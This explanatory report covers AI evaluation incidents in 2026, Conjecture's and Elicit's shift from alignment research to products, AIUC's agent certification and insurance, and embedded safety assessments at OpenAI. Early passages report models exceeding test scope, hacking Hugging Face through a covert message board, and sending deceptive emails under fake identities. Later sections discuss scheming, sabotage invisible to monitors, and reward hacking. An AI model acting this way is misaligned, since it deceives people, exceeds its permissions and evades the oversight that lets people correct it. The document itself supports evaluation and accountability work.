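Only some of that summer's incidents came from Irregular's tests. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating the incidents as one repeated failure. A model from Moonshot AI, for example, went out of bounds because its list of allowed connections was too permissive. In-house testing failed too. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI, where the models got out through a previously unknown flaw.

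Models also went beyond the scope of a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester. In the test, which began on 25 July, the institute deliberately gave models internet access without telling them clearly how they could use it. It later identified 19 events in which models exceeded the scope, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving models from another developer. Mythos 5 created fake online identities and sent deceptive emails to real software developers.

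The institute did much better at noticing and reporting the problem. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers after three days, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In early August it published a report giving the number of incidents, the models involved and the detection times, and committed to an independent review. It may have been watching more closely because it had chosen to allow internet access. It also had no paying customers whose announcements it had to wait for.

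These incidents provide little evidence about nonprofit testers. Anthropic planned to have METR, a nonprofit, review its transcripts, but none of the disclosures involved a test run by a nonprofit. That would count in nonprofits' favour only if they had run a similar number of cyber tests with the safeguards off, and there is no public count of such tests.

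## Conjecture and Elicit: alignment research that turned to products

Conjecture, a London startup, and Ought, the San Francisco nonprofit that created Elicit, both began without a product, researching how to align AI systems more capable than people. Conjecture later tried several products and was closing by March 2026. Elicit became a commercial tool for searching and summarising scientific papers.

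### Conjecture's plan in 2022

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture in April 2022. Leahy and Black had helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built some of the first large language models anyone could download. Alfour had run a company that developed software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. Conjecture raised about $10 million that year. Its backers, according to its founding statement (Conjecture, 2022), included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November.

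The founders made Conjecture a for-profit company because they thought this would let them raise money quickly and still expand their research freely. They kept complete control, with a supermajority of the voting shares and every seat on the board. They hadn't picked a product, but a footnote in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* suggests paid access to useful models, interpretability tools or ordinary online software. It adds that Conjecture could spend a significant amount of time on research first, and wouldn't need to build the most capable models to make a profit.

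Conjecture's first research agenda had three parts. One was a theory that a language model is best understood as a simulator, which imitates whatever kind of writer would have produced the text so far, rather than as an agent with its own goals. Another was interpretability methods that would work on models with billions of parameters. The third was a history of alignment research, meant to recover ideas that others had abandoned too soon. Conjecture also hosted an incubator for new researchers. It kept its results secret unless an internal review cleared them for release.

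### Cognitive emulation

Little of this lasted beyond the first year. The incubator ran one group of researchers, from August to October 2022, and seems to have fallen short of its aim of producing new research agendas. The two people behind the simulator theory left late that year. In *Conjecture*, a second-anniversary essay, Leahy (2024) admitted that most of what the company had tried hadn't worked and described "many months of dead ends".

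Leahy dates the first ideas for a replacement, called cognitive emulation, to late summer 2022. Conjecture announced it on 25 February 2023, in a summary that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The goal was now "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). Conjecture hoped to know in advance what a system could and couldn't do, without first giving it the right goals.

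The method was to divide a task into small steps like those a person would take, and to build each step from a language model and ordinary software. A bank might use one step to find a customer's disputed fee, another to look up the rule for that fee, and a third to compare the two. Staff could inspect the result of each step, which they can't do when a single model produces the whole answer.

This approach depends on how reliable each step is. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Completing 100-step tasks 99% of the time would require each step to be right about 99.99% of the time. Leahy claimed that Conjecture's building blocks worked "with perfect accuracy", but he gave no measurements. Even perfect steps wouldn't guarantee safety, because people could still combine them into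 a harmful plan.

Businesses also want software that does the same thing every time, and Leahy called cognitive emulation the AI they "actually want to buy". By February 2024 he said that Conjecture was "all in" on it and working with its first enterprise customers, whom he didn't name. The company had already released a consumer transcription tool, Verbalize, in early 2023. It competed with established services such as Otter and with OpenAI's free Whisper model, and had no obvious connection to alignment.

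Conjecture later described itself as having "always believed" that control was the core problem of advanced AI, and said this was what it had set out to solve. The 2022 announcement uses the word "control" only once, to say that the founders would keep control of the company. It discusses alignment instead, including deception and how AI systems learn human values. The two aims overlap, since both address the danger of AI that people can't control, but the later description makes the change of plan look smaller than it was.

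### The critique of 2023

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on forums that AI safety researchers read. They judged that Conjecture's research, taken together, fell below the standard of a workshop paper, the least demanding kind that machine-learning conferences accept. They also thought the company had grown too fast, from four people in late 2021 to at least 22, before finding a line of research worth expanding.

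The critics' commercial argument has held up well. If Conjecture found a good product, a rival could copy it using a stronger model rented from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train stronger models itself, adding to the race it wanted to slow, or rent them too and help fund that race. The critics also suggested transferring the founders' votes to an outside board after a trigger, such as a certain level of investment.

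The critics also said that Conjecture misrepresented itself to funders and governments, but their sources were confidential, so readers couldn't check the claim and Conjecture couldn't answer it in detail.

Conjecture called the assessment a "hit piece". It said the critics had relied on outdated plans and private conversations, though it agreed that its research output had been weak. It also argued that the critics were worried about the wrong companies, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were openly trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The critics softened their tone and removed a few details but kept their main conclusions.

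A more useful objection came from a researcher with no stake in Conjecture, who pointed out that it was making many long-shot bets and that most should be expected to fail. He understood that it had started a new project about every two weeks. If each had a 2% chance of major success, a company running 26 in a year would have a 59% chance of no major successes. But a company with no good ideas would have none either, and another researcher replied by asking what else funders should go by. The critics thought $10 million and 20 people were a lot to commit before producing evidence either way.

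### Closure and a move to campaigning

In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, which treated safe AI as largely a matter of building "cognitive software" well. That year founders Leahy and Alfour also helped write *The Compendium*, which made a long case to a wider public against the race to build artificial general intelligence.

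In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Critics had predicted that Conjecture might struggle with its products and turn to building ever larger models. Conjecture said it was building its own "state of the art" models, but it never became a serious rival to OpenAI or Anthropic.

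### Ought's theory and Elicit's product

Ought had worked on a similar idea for years before Conjecture existed. Andreas Stuhlmüller founded it as a grant-funded nonprofit to study whether people could safely hand difficult thinking to machines. Its early experiments tested factored cognition, in which several people each answer one small part of a question without seeing the rest. Someone who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks might ask one person to find the trials, another to check how each trial chose its patients, and a third to compare death rates. If this worked, people might be able to check an AI system's answer part by part, even when the whole question was too hard for any one of them.

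Experiments with human participants were slow. As language models improved, Ought began using them for the small steps, which led to Elicit. A researcher types a question, and Elicit finds relevant papers and fills in a table with details such as the number of patients and the main result. It shows the passage an entry came from, so the researcher can check a number without reading the whole paper.

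In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who ran Ought with him, argued that such a tool might make AI safer. Developers can train a system by rewarding good results, or they can have it follow steps that people understand. Rewarding results works when someone can check them, as in chess. But nobody can score the results of a government's 20-year energy plan in time to train the system on them, and a system trained on people's approval may learn to write plans that only look good. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to show that a system built from visible steps could compete commercially, so that other developers would have a reason to build the same way. They also hoped better reasoning tools would help people make better decisions about AI.

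Ought spun Elicit out as a public benefit corporation in September 2023, with a $9 million seed round led by the venture firm Fifty Years. Elicit claimed more than 200,000 monthly users at the time. In February 2025 it raised a $22 million Series A at a valuation of $100 million, led by Spark Capital and Footwork. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought 22% of the company.

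Elicit's design still follows much of the theory. A company preparing a systematic review, which gathers all the good evidence on a medical question, can see why the software included or rejected each paper. But Elicit relies partly on models that OpenAI and Anthropic train largely by rewarding results. Elicit can show the steps between calls to a model, but what happens inside each call is as obscure as in any chatbot.

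The hope of influencing decisions about AI has less support. Elicit's customers are mostly people who need to read a lot of scientific literature, including staff at drug companies. Better evidence about medicines is valuable, but it does little to help anyone control an advanced AI system. Researchers trying to make models more powerful can use the same tool, so improving reasoning in general could speed up dangerous AI development as well as the work on preventing harm. Elicit could test its theory by measuring whether its users reach more accurate conclusions, since the number of users shows only that they find the tool convenient.

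### Investors, failed bets and changed minds

Conjecture's need for new money probably did more to turn it towards products than its existing investors did. They had little formal power because they couldn't outvote the founders, who had planned to sell products from the start. If each of 22 employees cost $250,000 a year, including computing, $10 million would have lasted less than two years. Conjecture had discussed its plans with FTX's grantmaking arm in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed. According to the critics, it then failed to raise most of the money it wanted from investors sympathetic to safety research and turned to ordinary venture capital.

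That explains the interest in products better than it explains the change in research. If Leahy's dates are right, Conjecture began work on cognitive emulation before FTX collapsed. The evidence that the earlier research failed comes mainly from Conjecture, which conceded in 2023 that its output had been weak. Leahy's later account of dead ends deserves some caution because he used it to introduce the approach he said had finally worked. Still, companies seldom exaggerate their failures, and the departures and the incubator's single cohort fit his account.

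Leahy's views also changed. At EleutherAI he had argued for releasing large models so that more people could study them, but by July 2022 Conjecture had a strict secrecy policy. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That year he also gave a talk at MIT arguing that interpretability, which had been one of Conjecture's main projects, would probably be dangerous by default. His move to ControlAI is the clearest evidence of the change, since neither investors nor customers gain from it. A founder who comes to believe that governments must stop superintelligence may see selling reliable software to businesses as a distraction. Conjecture's commercial difficulties may have made that conclusion easier to reach.

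Investors can't have caused Ought's original turn to a product, because Ought built Elicit as a nonprofit. Its experiments with people were slow, which gave it a research reason to change method, and better language models made the new method possible. Its founders seem to have kept the same theory throughout. Money better explains the new legal form, because Elicit needed investors to pay for engineers and computing. Since 2023, investors may have influenced which customers Elicit pursues, but drug companies would appeal to any business that sells literature reviews.

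### Who took up the abandoned work

Other organisations continued the interpretability research that Conjecture dropped. Conjecture's interpretability team, led by Lee Sharkey, had published early work on sparse autoencoders, the tool behind Goodfire's first product. Many of the team left after the company changed direction. Sharkey helped found Apollo Research and later joined Goodfire. Anthropic used autoencoders on a much larger scale. The method's later disappointing results gave Leahy's doubts some basis, but Conjecture gave up on it before anyone had tested it properly.

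Research on process supervision, which means checking steps instead of results, also continued after Ought's experiments ended. In 2023 OpenAI researchers found that rewarding a model for each correct step in a mathematics problem worked better than rewarding only correct final answers. Mathematics suits this approach because people can say whether a step is right. Ought had wanted to know whether it would work for questions where the steps themselves are open to argument, such as how much to trust a poorly run trial, but a company with paying customers has less time for that kind of experiment.

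No other company appears to have adopted cognitive emulation under that name, though many now build agents from smaller steps for commercial reasons. Conjecture's secrecy makes the approach hard to revive. The company withheld technical details because it feared they could help someone build dangerous systems, and researchers who asked for a concrete plan in 2023 got no answer. Unless Conjecture publishes those details, outsiders won't know whether cognitive emulation failed as a safety method or only as a business.

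## AIUC: certification and insurance for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, certifies AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for losses they cause. This gives buyers firmer assurance than Conjecture's customers had, since they had only Leahy's word that its software was reliable.

AIUC announced its launch in July 2025 with a $15 million seed round led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes its three founders: Rune Kvist, Anthropic's first product hire; Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the nonprofit tester METR; and Brandon Wang, who had started an underwriting business. Kvist compares their plan to car insurance, where drivers pay less if their car has airbags. In September 2026, *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026)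 reported a further $40 million in funding. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* gives about €34 million for the latest round and €47 million in total, which is consistent with the two dollar figures.

### One certification, step by step

The standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, according to Stan's *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (2026). The consultancy CompliancePoint lists 49 in its guide, *What is AIUC-1*, perhaps because AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

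| Category | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Keep one customer's data out of another's answers |
| Security | 9 | Detect attempts at prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Flag high-risk output for a person to review |
| Reliability | 4 | Have outside experts test for made-up answers |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks |

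Most of these controls protect the vendor and its customers. Only the last category is about catastrophic harm to society, and a vendor can meet that category's two controls by documenting its guardrails.

Suppose a startup sells banks an agent that handles refunds. To get it certified, the startup hires an auditor accredited by AIUC, and together they decide which controls apply. An agent that only staff use needs fewer controls than one that deals with customers. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify. The startup could certify a version that answers questions about refunds and leave out the version that pays them.

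The auditor then reads the startup's policies. It also inspects the live product's code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these audits. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for an international body of financial regulators, gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The auditor would look for a list of approved payment tools, a limit on the size or number of transactions, and a record of every tool use. Human approval of sensitive refunds is a supplementary control, so a vendor can pass without it.

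The agent then undergoes a technical test of about 5,000 simulated situations. Some would test whether the agent can be made to give an unauthorised refund or read another customer's records. AI systems run the tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check. The startup fixes the failures before the auditor writes its report. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The whole process can take five to ten weeks for a company that already has good AI governance.

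An agent that passed all 5,000 tests could still fail about 0.06% of similar ones, because an agent with that failure rate would pass them all about one time in 20. If a bank's customers created 100,000 comparable situations a year, the agent would fail in about 60 of them. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months. But the startup could switch to a new model the day after a test, and the bank might rely on outdated results for most of a quarter. AIUC told the regulators that any material change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions should lead to a new assessment of whatever the change affects.

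ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and runs voice agents for other businesses, was the first company with a policy. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced it in February. The policy covers financial losses from made-up answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). In August, Lovable, whose users build software by describing what they want, became the first coding-agent platform to pass AIUC's certification. Its insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market.

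Stan writes that the insurance covers customers who use a certified agent. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC says only that insurers can now cover what those customers' agents do. A bank should therefore read the policy before assuming it is protected. AIUC's policy limits don't appear to be public. Armilla AI (2026), a rival, offers up to $25 million in coverage per organisation.

### What a safer agent saves on its premium

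An insurer has to charge enough to pay the claims it expects, cover its costs, and allow for the possibility that its estimate is wrong. A simple formula for the yearly premium is

premium = p × L + c + u

where p is the chance of a claim in a year, L is the average claim, c covers selling the policy and handling claims, and u is an extra charge for uncertainty. Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance of causing a claim, and the average claim is $500,000. The startup then fixes what the tests found, which halves the chance. These figures are invented, as are the other charges in the table.

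| | Before the test | Chance halved, insurer convinced | Chance halved, insurer still unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (p × L) | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Costs (c) | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Uncertainty (u) | $6,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Premium | $20,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 |

Halving the chance of a loss cuts the premium by less than half, because the insurer's other costs stay the same. The discount is 40% if the insurer trusts the test enough to also cut its charge for uncertainty, and 25% if it doesn't.

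Either discount is small compared with the work involved. If certification cost $50,000 a year, the startup would save $8,000 of that at most. A 40% discount would pay for the certificate only if the premium were at least $125,000 before the discount. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) says that AIUC ties both the price and the availability of insurance to the audit. Availability probably matters more to a small vendor, because a bank may refuse to buy from a company without insurance, so the vendor would get certified mainly to win customers.

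Insurers also need evidence that agents with better test results cause fewer claims. If certification halved the annual claim rate from 2% to 1%, an insurer with 200 policies would expect two claims a year instead of four. But even if certification did nothing, the insurer would see two claims or fewer in about one year in four. It would need several years of records to tell the difference, and by then the agents would be running on different models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, similarly found that benchmark tests fall short of what insurers need.

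### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when claims are unrelated. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies at $20,000 each collects $20 million. Suppose it expects 20 claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If the claims are independent, the number will exceed 35 less than once in a thousand years. Even 35 claims would cost less than the insurer had collected.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents use the same model, and each year there is a 2% chance that an update makes every one of them fail. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but in a year with a bad update the insurer owes $500 million, or 25 times its premiums. The formula gives the same premium in both cases unless the insurer greatly increases u, and customers might not pay the higher price.

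Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that insurers carry risks they haven't modelled, concentrated on a few developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. AIUC has asked regulators to track how many institutions depend on the same model or agent platform. Certifying individual agents doesn't reduce this concentration risk much, because 1,000 carefully tested agents can still depend on the same model.

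Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, point out that insurers may also struggle to decide whether an agent's repeated error counts as one claim or many. If an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $60 each, the total is $600,000. Under a policy that makes the policyholder cover the first $1,000 of each claim, the insurer would pay $599,000 if the errors counted as one claim and nothing if they counted as 10,000. If each loss were larger, the insurer might prefer to treat them as a single claim, because it would then pay only up to one limit.

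Nobody has a reliable estimate of the annual probability of an AI catastrophe, and insurers have no record of past ones to estimate it from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. If the probability were one in 1,000, the expected annual loss would be $100 million. If it were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $1 million. Covering $100 billion in damage would take 4,000 policies at Armilla's maximum limit.

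The report argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. That would be a large improvement, but most of a $100 billion loss would still fall on the victims, and the premium wouldn't reflect that uninsured loss. Cheaper insurance therefore gives a vendor little reason to prevent damage beyond its policy limit. *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (Levine, 2025) observes that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue.

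### Insurers back away from AI

Until recently, most business policies neither included nor excluded AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and it can leave them paying for a risk they never priced. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) cites AIUC's report, which puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in such policies. These include cyber, general liability and directors' liability policies, as well as errors and omissions policies, which pay when a company's mistakes cost its clients money. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) adds that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC sells such a product, but insurers' behaviour suggests that they are worried too.

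In 2025 some insurers introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in directors' policies and errors and omissions policies, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for American insurers, released exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes general liability coverage for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives Verisk's definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system that can create text, images or code.

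Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, a real risk for chatbots. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over statements about it in Google's AI search summaries. CG 40 47 matters less to a bank whose agent quotes the wrong fee, because general liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses anyway. An AI exclusion in the bank's errors and omissions policy would matter much more.

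Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use Verisk's wording. According to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of AI exclusion filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA together made almost 28%. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* explains that a filing lets the insurer add the exclusion at a later renewal, possibly with little warning. Customers may therefore still have cover after a filing. Other insurers cap what they pay for AI losses, or require customers to disclose how they govern AI. An AIUC-1 certificate could help a company answer those insurers even if it never bought a policy through AIUC.

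Exclusions create demand for separate AI insurance, and Armilla cited them when it raised its limit in January 2026. Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. The policy is meant to cover agents that exceed their authority, expose data or run up large usage charges. But specialist insurers also turn down some risks. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla avoids medical diagnosis and mental health applications, where a mistake could badly hurt someone. Companies in these fields may have the most trouble buying cover, even though they may want it more than others do.

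Kvist told Goldman that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. But Deloitte expects worldwide AI insurance premiums of up to $4.8 billion by 2032, about a hundredth of Kvist's figure.

### Laws that require an audit

Governments can create customers for assurance more directly by making audits compulsory. Illinois SB 315 requires frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, so auditors can prepare for a date when these developers must hire them.

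California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from September 2026, concern AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. A developer might pay a lot for that protection, but it would also have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 began as a public register of AI auditors, with a way for people to report misconduct. A register would help customers avoid auditors with a bad record, but it wouldn't create new customers.

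Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the supplier of a credit-scoring system can generally assess it without an outside body, which limits how many customers the Act will create for auditors. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing. The EU's voluntary code for them also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases.

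Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it has already led to some work for outsiders, including the experts OpenAI agreed to admit in November.

Most of this demand will go to organisations that can examine a frontier model or a high-risk system. AIUC-1 is a standard for individual agents, and none of these measures requires a refund agent to have a certificate. AIUC still depends mainly on banks and other buyers asking their vendors for one.

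### When the audited company pays

A vendor that wants an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its own auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser notes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged confidence in SOC 2, an older certificate for companies that handle other people's data. If one auditor asks for six months of logs and another accepts a written policy, a busy startup will be tempted to hire the second.

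AIUC has its own conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so more certificates mean more business for it at almost every stage. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed, partly because a strict agency could lose the next deal to a more lenient one.

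AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. This depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If it kept a fifth of the $20,000 premium as commission and left all the risk to its partner insurers, it would earn $4,000 whether or not the agent failed, and the insurer would pay the $500,000 claim. AIUC would still have some reason to be careful, since repeated losses would eventually drive those insurers away, but a much weaker one. AIUC could settle this by publishing what share of losses it bears. It could also publish how many agents fail their first test, because buyers learn very little from a certificate that every agent gets.

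Outside endorsements add only a little to AIUC-1's credibility. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, began letting certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, but it had contributed to the standard.

Financial auditing has the same problem, since a company pays the firm that checks its accounts. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work. The company still pays, but its managers have less power over the auditor. Similar rules for AI would stop one firm from both fixing an agent and certifying it. They would also put AIUC's auditors under a body that earns nothing from certificates.

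A stronger remedy is to stop the audited company from choosing its auditor. In 2010 the US Senate backed a proposal for a public board to assign rating agencies to certain investments, but the final law only ordered a study. The approach worked in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team recheck some of the measurements. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

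Insurers could do something similar without waiting for a law. Kvist often points out that Toyota doesn't run its own crash tests. Car insurers fund the best-known American crash-test institute, however, whereas vendors pay for AIUC-1 audits. Armilla is closer to the crash-test model, because it tests a customer's AI before deciding whether to insure it. If several insurers paid for tests together and assigned the testers themselves, a vendor could no longer shop around for a lenient tester.

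## Apollo Research, METR and Transluce: similar work under different legal forms

Vendors choose and pay the auditors who check their agents for AIUC. A nonprofit tester that takes no money from the companies it tests would avoid that conflict of interest, though it might struggle to pay for enough staff. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, in which outside experts work inside an AI developer for weeks or months with access to its models and records. The participants are two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, and two public benefit corporations (PBCs), Apollo Research and Goodfire. Goodfire's main role is to help OpenAI's own researchers, but the other three have similar jobs, which allows a rough comparison of the two legal forms.

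In July, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, coordinating the attack on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Apollo's move from nonprofit to company

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. It began under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles legal duties for a project. On 20 January 2026, it announced that it was leaving its sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also expected safety for the most advanced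 AI to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

Apollo set up a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring and controlling AI coding agents and now offers a product called Watcher. It funded the team with a seed round of undisclosed size, led by Fifty Years, which had also led Elicit's seed round.

A charity can't simply give its property to an investor-owned company, so Apollo hired a valuation firm to price the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company paid the nonprofit that price. But research is hard to price before anyone has built a product on it. If the firm had valued Apollo's methods at $2 million and someone later bought the company for $200 million, the charity would still have only the $2 million. Apollo says it had told its foundation funders that it might become a PBC, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

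METR and Transluce have remained nonprofits. METR split off from another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023. Transluce, a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law, also makes Docent, software for analysing what AI agents have done, so a testing organisation doesn't need to become a for-profit company to develop a product.

### What the three agreed to

The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

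| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | PBC | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Task | Find out whether models covertly resist alignment or control | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Four months, with six people | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, training data and results, approved staff | Versions of the model saved during that run, training and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

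In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI chose which run METR would examine, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, though not on what it will cover.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developer's control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends partly on the fourth. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving any trace in its written reasoning, monitors may have found no attempts only because they missed them.

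Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose). It plans a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks.

All of these organisations need OpenAI's permission to use its confidential information. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

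Apollo has a harder time publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but they probably wouldn't know what it was.

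Transluce controls the wording of its report and will disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. However, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The full report will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, would therefore read the confidential work of a potential competitor.

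These terms are still better than some earlier ones. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

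Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. As of 2025, METR's policy was to refuse payment from developers for its evaluations but accept free access to their models and computing credits. It isn't clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo.

### Less than an employee can see

In September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee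 who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

The tasks are also narrower than many people expected. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. California's lawsuit against the company deals more directly with that question. ITPro reports that the state alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. An assessor who examines a single training run can't say much about a company's culture.

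Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, believes the company is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. All three criticised the new terms. They have a grievance against OpenAI but also know how it handles outside testers. The firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors, even ones OpenAI has approved.

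GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. OpenAI's programme gives Transluce a route to the Safety and Security Committee, but it is a six-week pilot, far short of the continuous assessment the paper recommends.

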